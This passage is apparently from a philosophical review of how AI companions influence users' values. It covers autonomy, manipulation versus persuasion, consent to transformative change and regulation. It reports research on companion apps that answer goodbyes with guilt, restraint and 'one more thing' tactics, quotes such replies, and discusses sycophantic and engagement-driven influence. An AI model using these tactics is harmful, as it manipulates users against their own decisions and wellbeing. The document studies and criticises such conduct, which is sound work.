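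A sycophantic companion can make someone more confident without improving their judgment, because it would have praised the opposite opinion too. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) identify a related difference between AI and human assistants. A human assistant has a position in the world apart from the employer's, while an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user's. When the AI acts as the user expects, it also helps form the habits behind those expectations.

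Independence is a harder condition for companions to meet than it appears, because the company can alter a companion at will. A person who relies on one for most moral advice therefore depends on decisions they have no part in, even though they don't have to obey it. On Oshana's view, choosing to subscribe wouldn't make them independent.

### Three people who come to love jazz

In a 2023 proposal, Nora Ammann draws on several of these ideas but directly addresses the legitimacy of a change. She borrows the term "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns a government's procedures. On her account, the two features of a process that matter most are how far the person determines it for themselves and course correction, the ability to slow, stop or redirect the change while it is under way. She allows that legitimacy may come in degrees and presents the account as a starting point.

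Her examples are three people who end up loving jazz. Daniel dozes off at a concert a friend has taken him to, but suspects he is missing something valuable. He spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts until he appreciates the music as his friend does. (Ammann takes the idea of this kind of striving from Agnes Callard's work on aspiration.) Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no particular opinion of jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

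Since the result is the same in both cases, the value of jazz can't explain why Daniel's seems fine and Elsa's doesn't. Ammann finds Finley's case mixed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to change either. The company's financial interests shaped what Finley saw, and compulsive viewing may have weakened Finley's ability to step back.

These examples support the general idea that process matters more strongly than they support Ammann's two features in particular. Daniel's and Elsa's cases differ in many ways, including honesty, drugs and the motives of the people around them, and any of these could explain our reactions. To isolate the effect of course correction, we would need two cases that differed only in whether the person could stop halfway.

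Course correction also faces a version of the problem that Beth raises. Ammann describes it as an ability to change direction if the person so chooses, but a cult influences what its members choose. After six months, Elsa may be free to leave but not want to. In *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Bullet Biting* (2013), Mele calls a value "unsheddable" over a period if the person can neither get rid of it nor weaken it much in that time. Being free to leave offers Elsa little protection once her devotion is unsheddable. To protect people, course correction has to be available early, while they still have enough of their old outlook to want it.

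### Changes that cannot be stopped midway

A reader of Ammann's proposal objected that some changes may be acceptable even though the person can't correct course partway through. The reader compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping in the middle would risk injury. Suppose a person wants such a change, and an idealised version of them, who knew more and had thought for longer, would also approve. The change would fail Ammann's test, but it is hard to see what would be wrong with it. The reader concluded that legitimacy depends only on the process, while acceptability also depends on the person's opinion.

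Ammann saw the appeal of this, but replied that there may not be a single idealised version of each person, and that nobody has a practical way to find out what it would approve of. She also admitted that her standard is cautious and will sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. She accepts this because she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

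Her answer is strongest when someone other than the traveller claims to know what the idealised traveller wants. It is weaker when the traveller knowingly commits to the crossing beforehand, because binding oneself is also a form of self-determination. Her two features then conflict, and she gives no rule for weighing them. This conflict should seldom arise with companions, because conversations can nearly always pause. A developer who built a companion that the user couldn't interrupt would need an unusually good explanation.

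### Preventing a legitimate change

Ammann argues that it can also be wrong to block legitimate changes. She asks us to imagine a society that systematically or arbitrarily keeps people from pursuits that might alter their values. Most of us would find such a society oppressive, because it exercises arbitrary power and stops people from shaping their own lives. Anyone who wants to remain free to change has reason to protect the same freedom for others. Adapting an argument from John Stuart Mill, she adds that people have often been mistaken about what is valuable, so they should preserve room to change their minds.

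Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse", in which an explicit measure gradually replaces the richer value it was meant to capture. When a school records grades, students pay more attention to what grades reflect and less to curiosity or wisdom, so they become less likely to notice that grades leave these out. Similarly, an AI assistant that suggests hobbies based on someone's recorded values could keep them from discovering anything the record omits, even without forbidding anything.

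This gives a moral reason to care about the backward pull that Tomašev and colleagues modelled. But Ammann claims only that blocking change is wrong in some circumstances. A friend who reminds someone of a promise to stop smoking hinders them from changing their mind, usually to their benefit.

### Where the accounts disagree about the four cases

The table applies four of the accounts to the invented cases. For Ana, Ben and Chitra, the verdicts concern the change, and for Omar they concern the ambition he has kept.

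| | Endorsement | Christman's 2009 test | Relational accounts | Ammann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her own | Probably her own | Depends on whether she trusts her own judgment more | Mostly legitimate |
| Ben | Unclear, as he hasn't reflected | Unclear | Troubling | Mixed, like Finley |
| Chitra | Her own | Depends on how she would react to the companion's part in it | Depends on one's view of her congregation | Mostly legitimate |
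| Omar | His own, if he still approves | Probably his own | Troubling if his self-respect depends on the praise | A legitimate change may be blocked |

Ana's case causes the least disagreement because she wanted to care less about status before her companion did anything about it. The doubts are about what replaced that concern, which the companion helped choose. But she knew what the conversations were for, so she was well placed to redirect them.

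Ben has never asked himself whether he wants to prefer the companion to his friends, so in this one respect he resembles Frankfurt's wanton. On Dworkin's revised view, he might still be autonomous, since he is capable of asking. Relational accounts give reason for concern sooner, because Ben is losing contact with people who know him and can disagree with him, and their recognition may be part of what supports his judgment. He can phone a friend whenever he likes, but little in his evenings would prompt him to wonder whether he should.

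Chitra endorses her departure from her faith and reached it through months of argument that she started herself. Christman's test becomes difficult to apply if she discovers that the companion would have been just as encouraging had she been moving towards a stricter faith. She might conclude that the decision was entirely hers because the companion merely followed her, or she might feel that nobody had properly tested her reasons. On relational accounts, leaving her congregation may have increased her autonomy if the congregation treated women as inferior, but may have reduced her autonomy if it gave her the confidence to think for herself. These accounts are also hard to apply to her case, because her parents and her companion's developers could disagree about which effect leaving had for the same reasons that they disagree about religion.

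Omar is the hardest case for historical accounts. He wanted to be a surgeon before the companion had any influence on him, so his ambition passes Christman's original test, which examines how a desire developed. A historical test would also have to examine why the ambition has lasted. His endorsement is no better as evidence, because he tends to feel committed to surgery just after the companion has praised him for it. Ammann's account identifies the problem most directly: the companion keeps interrupting a change Omar began himself. Yet the same reminders could be legitimate if he had asked for them to get him through a bad year of training, as long as he could still tell the companion to stop.

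## Manipulation and how it differs from persuasion

Omar's companion could ask whether he still has his old reasons for his ambition, or tell him how disappointed it would be if he gave up. Most people would see nothing wrong with the question but would call the talk of disappointment manipulative. Accounts of autonomy that rule out changes someone else produced by improper means rely on this distinction, so they need a definition of manipulation.

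Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option, as when a robber demands money at gunpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that much influence fits neither description and still seems harmless. For example, people dress up for job interviews, and health campaigns use graphic pictures that tell smokers nothing new. A definition of manipulation has to include guilt trips without including every appeal to emotion. It also has to cover everyday tactics, which are far less drastic than the overnight replacement of Beth's values.

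### Four definitions of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which subverts a person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. Under this definition, manipulation threatens autonomy because people can't weigh or resist an influence they don't know about. The Hong Kong chatbot that concealed its aim of shifting moral ratings is a clear example.

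Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father Mike, who thinks the city is dangerous, keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She cancels out of guilt. Mike's tactic is obvious, yet it seems manipulative.

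Klenk also objects that, if manipulation must be hidden, a salesman who plays on a customer's pride stops manipulating once the customer notices. Whether he manipulated the customer would then depend on how alert the customer was, and the easiest remedy would be to educate customers rather than restrain salesmen. Defenders could avoid this by requiring only an attempt to hide the influence, but Mike doesn't try to hide anything.

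Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a form of trickery. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous without grounds. A companion would manipulate Ben if it convinced him that his friends secretly found him tiresome when they didn't.

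This definition leaves out open pressure. A teenager who nags for a phone until a parent buys one needn't create any false belief or misplaced emotion. Mike is also a problem for the definition, because Noggle's 1996 version uses the manipulator's own standards, and Mike sincerely thinks Janice ought to feel guilty. In 2025 Noggle widened the theory to say that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. On this version, people who yield to pressure make the mistake of acting against their better judgment. That fits someone who gives in and regrets it at once. But a tired parent might sensibly decide that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone, and the nagging would still be manipulative.

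Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset him. The patient isn't convinced but takes the drug to protect the relationship. A companion that turned cold whenever its user disagreed would exert the same kind of pressure. Iago is a counterexample because he can manipulate Othello without pressure, just by leaving a handkerchief where it will arouse suspicion. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept such cases and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers both kinds of case but doesn't explain what they have in common.

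On Klenk's definition, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and chooses a method for bringing it about without caring whether the method reveals any reasons that person has for it. A salesman who appeals to a customer's pride may be right that the car suits the customer. He is still manipulative if he would have made the same appeal anyway, as long as it sold cars. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan thoroughly.

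The trouble with this definition is its breadth. A parent who gets a toddler into a coat by turning it into a race isn't trying to reveal the reasons for wearing coats, so this counts as manipulation, though few people would object to it. A lot of ordinary selling would count as well. Klenk accepts this because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral term and leaves open which cases are wrong. His position is consistent, but judging whether a companion changed a user's values legitimately then requires a further test.

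Some philosophers doubt that any definition will fit everything people call manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suggests finding the specific feature of an influence that prompts the accusation and asking whether that feature is objectionable. This approach is sensible for AI companions because different features need different remedies. Disclosure may help with a hidden aim, for example, but it does little about a guilt trip.

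### Whether warmth is a manipulative means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists charm first among the tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation, and warmth is much of what users want from a companion. Suppose Chitra reads an argument about suffering on an online forum and dismisses it. A year later, her companion, which she has come to love, makes the same argument and she accepts it. The argument is relevant and honestly presented, but she wouldn't have accepted it from anyone else.

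Her affection could have had this effect in different ways. She may have been too defensive on the forum to think the argument through, but felt safe enough with the companion to do so. In that case, affection helped her weigh the argument. Or she may have agreed because disagreement felt disloyal, so that affection took the place of a reason. A transcript might not show which happened, so it would help to know whether she still finds the argument convincing when a stranger makes it and someone she respects argues the other side. It would also help to know whether she would have accepted a poor argument from the companion just as readily.

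Different facts about Chitra's case matter under each definition. If manipulation is hidden influence, it matters whether she realises how much her affection contributed to her loss of faith, and if it is trickery, whether she is more confident than the argument warrants. Klenk would ask why the companion was warm. A human friend's warmth usually isn't a method of changing anyone's mind. A company may train a companion to be warm because warmth keeps people subscribed. That shows indifference to Chitra's reasons, but the company wanted her to stay subscribed, not to lose her faith.

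According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception pervade human relationships and are often valuable, and that courtship may even require them. She adds that people who have been manipulated still make their own choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation* similarly argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. If so, critics of AI companions have to show a loss of autonomy, not just infer it from manipulative tactics.

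The courtship example gives limited support to commercial companions, however, because people who are dating expect each other to be charming and know roughly why. Patricia Greenspan offers a more useful view, that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which vary between relationships. Someone who turns to a companion for comfort after work hasn't thereby agreed to let it try to change their religious beliefs.

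Warmth is most clearly manipulative when it depends on what the user believes. If Chitra's companion became affectionate when she expressed doubt and distant when she mentioned prayer, it would be pressuring her, however good its arguments were. Steady warmth doesn't penalise disagreement, but it may still make her more likely to accept whatever the companion says, so the companion has good reason to suggest that she also discuss her doubts with other people.

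### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Emotional tactics are easier to identify when a user tries to leave, because what the user wants is clear. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps by having a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which were manipulative.

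The rates of manipulative replies were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave politely, but one app is not enough to tell whether its finances, its purpose or its training made the difference.

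De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
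|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint (grabbing the user's arm) | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
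| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. All five tactics in the experiment kept people talking significantly longer than the neutral farewell did, but enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear "one more thing", and anger accounted for some of the extra messages that all five tactics produced.

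The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a tactic. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One participant reassured a chatbot that had said it feared being left alone. People evidently extend the courtesy they show each other to machines, so companions can exploit it.

The experiment doesn't prove that manipulation itself caused the effect. Most of the tactics invited an answer, whereas the neutral reply ended the conversation, so a friendly question might have kept people just as long. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the tactics didn't override their own decision to leave. The extra time was short, and staying another minute is not a change of values. Still, if Ben's companion did this every night, Ben would have less time for other people.

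In a further study by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,137 adults each read one of the replies. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Emotional neglect and restraint also made people more inclined to stop using the app and warn others about it. The promise of one more thing had no such effect, although it had kept people talking longest. A company that dropped only the tactics its customers complained about would probably keep the most effective one.

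### When nobody intended the influence

De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies build in these tactics to keep users, but the replies alone don't show who, if anyone, intended them. Some of the apps offer user-created characters, and a character written as a jealous lover may grab someone's arm because the role calls for it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible causes of harmful behaviour, including examples of it in the training data and training that rewards engagement.

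People can manipulate without consciously intending to. The philosopher Kate Manne imagines a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, which is why she gives them, though she doesn't realise it. Joan has a mind that could contain a hidden motive, but it is disputed whether language models have anything comparable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) warns that fluent conversation makes people see a mind behind the words but isn't good evidence of one.

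Researchers can apply some of the definitions without determining what the companion intended. They can find out whether a user knew about an influence, or whether the user lost the companion's affection by disagreeing. Noggle's 1996 definition is harder to apply because it depends on what the manipulator regards as faulty. Other philosophers judge faultiness objectively, and on their version researchers need only check whether the companion's claims were false.

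Klenk originally defined manipulation by the manipulator's aims, and suggested that machines unable to understand reasons might be able to influence people only by manipulating them. If so, such a companion's best arguments would count as manipulation, just as its flattery would. His later definition, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, depends on what explains the choice of method. For a trained model, that means whether training favoured a kind of reply because it revealed reasons or merely because it got results. Often both will be true, since human raters reward clear explanations as well as flattery, so a companion's influence could be manipulative to a degree.

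*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses four features of manipulation that researchers could look for separately: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It does not settle on a single definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues test for this incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and checking whether a path runs from the system's decision, through the user's state of mind, to the system's reward. If developers reward a companion for a user's total approval over a year, such a path exists, because a reply today could make the user easier to please next month. The system may never learn to exploit that path, but rewards that cover a longer period give it more opportunities to do so.

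As they use the term "intent", a system intends an effect if its behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning towards some objective, whether or not the system is conscious. One possible test is to block a tactic and see what happens. If a companion switched to cliffhangers when it could no longer use guilt to keep Ben online, it would be reasonable to conclude that keeping him online was the objective.

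Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable measure, because they may misunderstand the system, and the question may itself encourage them to say that the system influenced them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Janice fits neither description. She could see what her father was doing and had no reason to welcome it, but he left her free to go to New York.

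To measure harm, researchers would compare how a person fares with how they would have fared without the influence. Comparing them with their former self isn't enough, because people change anyway, often for the better. It is difficult to estimate how they would have changed without the system, and deciding whether the difference is harmful requires a value judgment. Chitra's parents might see her loss of faith as a grave harm even if she sees it as a liberation.

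Each feature also makes manipulation harder to define. A definition that doesn't require intent would count a system as a manipulator even if it used a harmful, covert tactic only once, by chance. Requiring intent means someone has to measure it, and researchers don't agree on how. Incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues expect them to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn. Developers can also do more about incentives than about the other features, because they choose what to reward.

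### Permissible change and preference manipulation

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from preference manipulation. To draw the line, they consider people's "preference-change preferences", which are preferences about how their preferences form. Someone can want a result and still object to how it came about. Suppose Ana wants to care less about status. She might still be angry to learn that her companion had achieved this by quietly belittling her colleagues.

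Franklin and colleagues draw on a philosophical account of autonomy to reject induced addiction and subliminal influence, which leaves people unable to understand why they have a preference. They accept learning and deliberate work on one's own character. In their view, people have strong reason to want methods that are not manipulative, serve their interests and help them towards their own goals.

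Developers could put this into practice by asking users in advance which kinds of influence they would accept. That wouldn't help much with Ben, who has never considered whether convenience should decide whom he confides in. A companion might also change the user's preferences about influence, in which case their later approval would be as doubtful as any other manufactured endorsement. A rule that influence should serve people's existing goals offers no guidance when those goals are themselves changing, as Chitra's are.

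### What the law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban covers a system only if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
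3. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act that Franklin and colleagues quote mentioned only subliminal techniques. The final wording is broader and could cover a guilt trip that the user notices. The meaning of "purposefully" is less clear for a system that learned to manipulate in training. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats intent as a way to exclude systems that manipulate people only incidentally. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could infer a chatbot's intent from its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. The Act's preamble adds that a company needn't have intended the harm.

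The ban doesn't cover Ana's companion, since she asked for its help and seems better off. Ben's doesn't manipulate him just by being available. If it also kept him from leaving by promising one more thing, a regulator could call that a manipulative technique, but would have to prove that it impaired his ability to decide and that his lost evenings amounted to significant harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that losses of time that are trivial on their own can add up to years.

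Chitra made a major decision that may have ended close relationships. But her companion gave her reasons, and the ban would apply only if the companion had also deceived her or otherwise impaired her judgment. Agreeing with her too readily would probably not be enough, particularly if nobody had designed it to do so. Omar keeps postponing a decision, and even if staying on his current path counts as one, it is doubtful that praise is a manipulative technique or that missing out on a career he once wanted is a significant harm.

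The ban therefore doesn't clearly cover any of the four cases, partly because it concerns decisions, and people's values can change long before they act on them. A high threshold is still reasonable for an outright ban, because few people would want regulators to prohibit a chatbot whenever an adult changed her mind about God.

Laws written for AI companions have mostly dealt with dangers other than manipulation. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable user might think it was human, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also provide break reminders and take measures against sexually explicit content. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, likewise requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion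 isn't human. Neither law, as enacted, sets general limits on how a companion may influence an adult's values.

Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 addressed influence more directly by prohibiting emotional manipulation and barring companies from designing companions to replace users' social lives or control users psychologically. They also required companions to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, which would rule out most of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found.

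## Consent to becoming someone with different values

A companion could avoid every manipulative tactic and still change what a user values without the user ever agreeing to it. Consent is an obvious safeguard, since it can make acceptable an act that would otherwise wrong someone, as when a surgeon cuts into a patient. Ana seems to have given it when she asked her companion to help her care less about status. But she couldn't know beforehand what it would be like to be a person whom promotions hardly trouble, or what she would come to care about instead. Her case raises a general puzzle:

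1. To consent fully to something, a person must understand what it involves.
2. Nobody can understand certain changes in values before undergoing them.
3. So nobody can consent fully to those changes.

Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to dispute one of the premises, or show that something less than full consent is enough.

### Vampires and parents

The second premise comes from a 2014 book by the philosopher L. A. Paul. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019), her summary of the book, begins with Dracula offering someone a single chance to become a vampire. The person has toured castles in Romania and talked to vampires, including an old friend who is sure they will love it. The person still doesn't know what being a vampire is like, because the only way to find out is to become one.

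An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could learn only by having it, as seeing colour for the first time does. It is personally transformative if it changes their core preferences or their sense of who they are. Paul calls an experience transformative if it is both.

Her main real-life example is having a first child. A couple can read the research and question their friends, but they may want to base the decision on what their own lives as parents would be like, and they can't learn that from anyone else. Some people find that parenthood doesn't suit them, while others change so much that they welcome what it does to their lives. Becoming a vampire may also have changed the standards by which the friend judges it, which further weakens his advice. The same doubt applies to testimonials from contented users of companion apps.

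Ethicists have applied this puzzle to medicine. Santa Clara University's *Transformative Experiences* concludes that such experiences can make consent impossible, while BMJ's *Can unpredictability undermine consent?* (2025) disputes a similar argument about abortion. Requiring patients to know how a procedure will feel is certainly too strict, because hardly anyone could then consent to a first operation. Doctors normally explain the purpose, risks and alternatives, and patients judge these by their own values. This works less well when the treatment may change those values.

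### Opting, converting and drifting

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 2006 that big decisions aren't subject to rationality because they tend to transform the person who makes them. She also distinguished three ways in which people's lives take a new direction. Someone who opts knows they face a major choice and makes it deliberately. Someone who converts takes up a new outlook dramatically, as in a sudden religious conversion. Someone who drifts takes many small steps and may realise only later that they have made a major change.

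Consent fits opting best, because a person who opts can be asked at the moment of decision. Ben drifted into replacing his friends without ever deciding to, so nobody could have asked him to agree to it. A consent form on the day he installed the app would have had to describe a change that neither he nor the company expected. Chitra's decision to leave her faith looks more like opting, but she may have drifted toward it over months of conversation.

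Drifting also weakens the second premise. A person can't know what being a vampire is like before becoming one, but Ben knew what another evening with his companion would be like. He could understand each step, though he didn't see where the steps were leading. So consent during the change is more promising than consent before it.

### Choosing a future one can't imagine

Paul's solution is to change what the person is choosing. A couple who can't compare life with and without a child can still decide whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become. They understand that choice well enough to make it, so in a sense they can consent to the discovery.

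But every transformation offers discovery. On this view, a user curious about who they might become would have agreed to whatever their companion made of them, including someone they would now despise. Paul's solution explains how a person can rationally choose to be transformed, but consent must also limit what somebody else may do to them.

Bloom (2019), in *Arguing with the Vampire*, disagrees with Paul mainly about how much data on other people should inform such a choice. A prospective user could learn from statistics how often people like them changed in a particular way, even if not how the change felt. For companions, those statistics don't yet exist.

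Richard Pettigrew offers a way to calculate such choices in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, a rational choice gives some weight to the values of each of a person's past, present and expected future selves. Suppose Chitra is still undecided about her faith and scores, from 0 to 10, how well leaving or staying would satisfy each self. The two options would produce different future selves, so each row uses the future self that its option would produce.

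| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self | Total with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Stay | 9 | 6 | 7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The first total for leaving is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.4. Staying has the higher total when the present self is weighted most, and leaving does when the future self is. Chitra can also account for her uncertainty about the future. If she thought life outside her faith was equally likely to score 9 or 3, she could use the average, 6, and staying would then have the higher total with either set of weights.

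This shows that a person can reason about a change they can't imagine, provided they can put rough numbers on it and compare the satisfaction of selves who care about different things. It is less useful for judging what a companion may do. If a companion could make people pleased with whatever they had become, the future self's score would rise, and giving that score a heavy weight would favour the companion's influence regardless of how it changed them.

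Agnes Callard, whose work Ammann draws on in the example of Daniel and jazz, disputes the second premise more directly in *Aspiration* (2018). She thinks people often come to value something by working at it, guided by a partial grasp of why it matters. A student in a music class may even bribe herself with chocolate to keep listening. She knows her present reasons are inadequate and expects to understand the real ones later. Callard believes people usually become parents gradually in this way too.

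If Callard is right, understanding grows gradually as the change proceeds, and an aspiring person can consent to each lesson based on what the last one taught her. But she also depends on teachers whose judgment she can't yet assess, and a teacher who calls every attempt marvellous can't show her what she is still missing. A sycophantic companion would therefore be a poor guide. Callard's account doesn't help in Ben's case, because he wasn't trying to become anything.

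### Interfering in someone else's transformation

Pettigrew and Callard mostly consider the person who is changing. A companion is like a friend who could influence the outcome. In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) asks what such a friend may do. In one of his cases, Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid job in the city to become a schoolteacher, and his best friend Shireen considers trying to stop him.

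Akhlaghi concludes that permission to interfere in someone's transformation can't depend on how it would turn out for them. Shireen could argue that teaching would be bad for Siavash because he has expensive tastes and would see less of his workmates. But he might keep the friends and lose the tastes, and Shireen can't know this until he has made the change. Even if she could, his present and future interests may conflict, and favouring either seems arbitrary.

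He proposes that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to decide for themselves whether to discover who they will become by making a transformative choice. He bases this right on the value of helping to shape who one becomes. Other people have a duty not to interfere unless something outweighs the right, as when someone wants to find out what a killing spree is like. The right is stronger when a choice is more likely to affect core values, so interfering with someone's decision to go to university needs a much better justification than interfering with their first cheeseburger.

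Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference, along with force and manipulation. A good argument respects a person's ability to reason, but it can still stop them from making the decision for themselves if it comes too early or too forcefully. It can also be disrespectful to argue as if one knew what the choice would be like for the other person.

A companion could easily make both mistakes. When Chitra raises a doubt, it may give her a polished case for unbelief within seconds, before she has worked out what is bothering her. It may then tell her that she would feel freer outside the church, which it has no way of knowing. This concern about timing and false authority goes beyond the worry about manipulation, because it applies even if the companion's reasons are excellent and its motives harmless. However, according to Christ's College, Cambridge, where Akhlaghi worked, he grants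 that some advice, such as factual information, can be permissible when the person has asked for it.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, accept that people are justified in interfering in such choices, even by reasoned argument, less often than they suppose. But they deny that a new moral right is needed to explain this. They argue that the right can't hold for a wide range of transformative choices, and that it would hold for many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. They also argue that ignorance of the future is at least as much a problem for Akhlaghi's account as for the answers he rejects. The would-be killer is an awkward case for Akhlaghi, because it is strange to suppose that a murderer has a right to self-discovery that is merely outweighed by his victims' lives. These objections leave the practical advice about companions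 largely intact, because it depends on the part of Akhlaghi's view that his critics accept.

Akhlaghi asks when someone may prevent a transformation, whereas people mostly worry that companions might cause one. Silver (2026) addresses this opposite case in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, arguing for a right of "self-affirmative autonomy", which entitles people to stay as they are when they could make a transformative choice. They have shaped themselves through their own earlier decisions, and they may stand by the result even if changing would make them better off.

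Silver's most extreme example is an altered version of *The Terminator*, in which a man from the future demands that Sarah Connor have a child because her son will be needed to save humanity. Perhaps she ought to agree, but Silver thinks demanding it could still wrong her. He finds a similar wrong when someone takes a job in a very different culture and simply expects their spouse to come along. People can waive the right, and some may forfeit it, as a bully might by mistreating others.

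Silver borrows Akhlaghi's broad notion of interference, so a campaign of persuasion could in principle violate this right too. Silver's cases support that extension only weakly, because they involve demands and expectations, and a person can ignore an argument more easily than a spouse's plans. Still, the cases suggest that trying to transform a person requires a better reason than influencing them in smaller ways, and a company's wish to keep a subscriber would hardly be a good enough reason.

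Together, the two rights protect Chitra's freedom to leave her faith or keep it, and her companion should be slow to campaign for either choice. If she asks for help with one of them, the companion may do more, but how much depends on what she asked for.

### Consent in stages

Ana couldn't consent to the particular values she would hold after six months. She could have consented to several things that she did understand at the start:

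- The direction of the change. She wants to care less about status, and has not asked to care less about money or her colleagues.
- The method. The companion may ask about her day and point out when she is comparing herself with others, but it may not belittle the people she envies.
- Checkpoints. Every six weeks they stop, and she rereads what she wrote at the beginning about what mattered to her.
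- Withdrawal. She can end the project at any time without giving a reason, and the companion will neither argue nor sulk.

This arrangement replaces full consent to the outcome with informed consent to a process, renewed as her understanding grows. It suits aspiration well. It could also cover a drifting user like Ben if, when his pattern of use changed, the company asked whether he had meant to spend so many evenings this way.

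Every checkpoint should include a comparison with the user's original baseline. Suppose Ben sees friends four evenings a month, and that number falls by one every three months. If each quarterly review covers only the change since the last one, it shows a loss of one evening a month, which he might well accept. After a year he sees nobody, whereas a comparison with the starting point would have revealed the trend by the second review. The baseline should preferably be in the user's own words, since a companion's summary of how they used to feel could also influence them.

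The reviews would be better still if the companion didn't conduct them. Ana may be reluctant to disappoint it, and it may have taught her to describe her progress in its own terms. She could choose a friend at the outset to ask the questions. The friend would look for changes Ana hadn't asked for, such as a new contempt for ambitious people, but wouldn't decide whether her new values were good.

Even so, staged consent can fail. Ana might approve every step and end up as someone her earlier self would have found smug. The same can happen at university, and few people would call a graduate's values illegitimate for that reason. The stages give Ana a series of real chances to refuse, each with more knowledge than the last.

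### A commitment that a later self rejects

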